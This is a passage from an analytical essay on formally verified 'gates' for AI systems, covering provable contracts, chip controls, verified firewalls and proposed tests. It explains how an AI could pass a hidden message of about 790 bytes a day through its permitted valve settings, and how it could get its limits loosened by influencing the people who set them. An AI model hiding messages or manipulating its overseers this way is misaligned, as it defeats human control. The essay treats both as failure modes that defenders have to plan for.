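Some changes make the model true while leaving the harm in place. Suppose an AI orders a medicine for a warehouse, and the model assumes that hospitals never use more than 500 packs a day. If a delivery takes 14 days, a gate can require at least 7,000 packs in stock or already due to arrive in time. An outbreak then raises demand to 900 packs a day, at which rate 7,000 packs would last less than eight days. The company can restore the bound by refusing to ship more than 500 packs a day. The warehouse never runs out, as the specification requires, but hospitals go short by 400 packs a day, which the gate doesn't measure.

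Contracts are the weakest way to enforce a bound. A customer may break an agreement never to draw more than 300 MW, while a circuit breaker that opens at 300 MW doesn't depend on the customer's good faith. This is the reasoning behind Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts, which would replace a legal promise with hardware that can't carry out a forbidden action.

Their proposal would extend the method from one site to the whole world. Protected GPUs constrain AI only if nobody can get enough unprotected ones, so they call for global industry standards and control of chip factories and their supply chains. At that scale, the obstacle is getting governments and companies to agree, whatever the state of the mathematics. Ammann's judgement about international consensus is directly relevant to this obstacle.

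### Effects outside the modelled state

A guarantee limited to one domain covers only the harms in its specification, and only when they are caused through channels in its model. For example, the gate on a data centre's cooling can keep the water below 25 °C while the servers run a program that attacks a hospital.

For a simple AI with one output, this gap is small. When the water tank is at 1 m, the gate permits an inflow between 0.30 and 0.50 m, so an AI that chooses in steps of 0.01 m has 21 options. If it chooses once a minute, it could send about 790 bytes of hidden message a day, or roughly 130 words, to somebody reading the flow meter. That might be enough to leak a secret, but the AI couldn't do much else with it. It is therefore sensible for the gate to include cutting the AI off from email, the internet and the valve's maintenance software, and technicians can inspect that separation.

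The gap is much larger for an AI agent that writes code and sends messages, because each extra channel needs its own model. Critics of provable safety point out that a program might send only ordinary requests to a server and still trigger an unknown bug. To prove that this can't happen, the verifier would need the code of every server the program might contact. A programmer can prove that a program meets its specification, but proving that it harms nothing else is a much larger task. The problem is worse for a new DNA sequence, since the human body has no source code to check.

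A gate at the receiving end is often the better solution. If the hospital's own system accepts only well-formed requests from authorised users, its owner needs to model only that system, not the intentions of any AI elsewhere. Dalrymple's current example of a useful proof is such a gate, a formally verified firewall for the links that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now run over the internet. A firewall protects only what is behind it, so each owner has to install one, and for some harms there is no owner who could install one.

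An AI could also get around a gate by influencing the people who set its limits, for example by reporting how much money a limit is costing. It would never have to send the gate a forbidden action. People have loosened limits even when no AI asked them to. Citigroup's staff loosened a price limit from 5% to 15% and then didn't review it, and a researcher in Toronto raised an experiment's injection limit outside the approval step. The gate's proof assumes that the limits stay where its designers put them. A company can protect this assumption by requiring somebody independent of the AI's results to approve changes, but the guarantee then depends on a person's judgement again.

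### What each side could accept as evidence

The supporters have stated some of their tests. Dalrymple wanted to see a learned controller with verified bounds outperform uncertified ones in simulation and cope better with adverse events, and then an organisation keep a gated AI in production. Ammann adds that verified systems should survive real-world change and pressure from attackers. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals is for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will try to break each system.

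Success there would be good evidence that AI can make proofs practical at a larger scale. It would be little evidence about biology or markets, and a sceptic would be right to stay unconvinced about those. The harder problem is that the two sides may count the same event differently. If an attacker gets through a verified firewall with a stolen password, a supporter can say that the proof held, and a sceptic can say that it only moved the problem elsewhere. They could settle this in advance by publishing every assumption and agreeing to count any harm that results from a false one as a failure of the guarantee. A supporter who expects such failures to be rare should welcome the rule. If ten sites ran for five years without a failure, the usual rule of thumb would put the yearly failure rate below about 6% per site, with 95% confidence.

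The wider claim needs a test in a domain that engineers can't isolate. DNA synthesis would be a fair choice, since Tegmark and Omohundro name it themselves. They would need a specification that blocks dangerous sequences absent from any existing list, without blocking most useful orders. Independent biologists could hold back a set of known dangerous sequences and check whether the gate stops them, without making any DNA. Passing would exceed what the critics expect, though it wouldn't prove that the gate stops every dangerous sequence. Repeated failure would suggest that guarantees for such machines extend only to what the list covers.

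For physical systems, a return to ARIA's original plan would answer the question most directly. Ammann leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, and the programme is due to finish at the end of that year. A gate on a few thousand home batteries and car chargers would be small enough to fund and would involve real weather and customers, and equipment from many manufacturers. The operator could publish the assumed limits on demand and device failures beforehand, then let an AI run the devices through a winter and record each time demand or failures went outside those limits.
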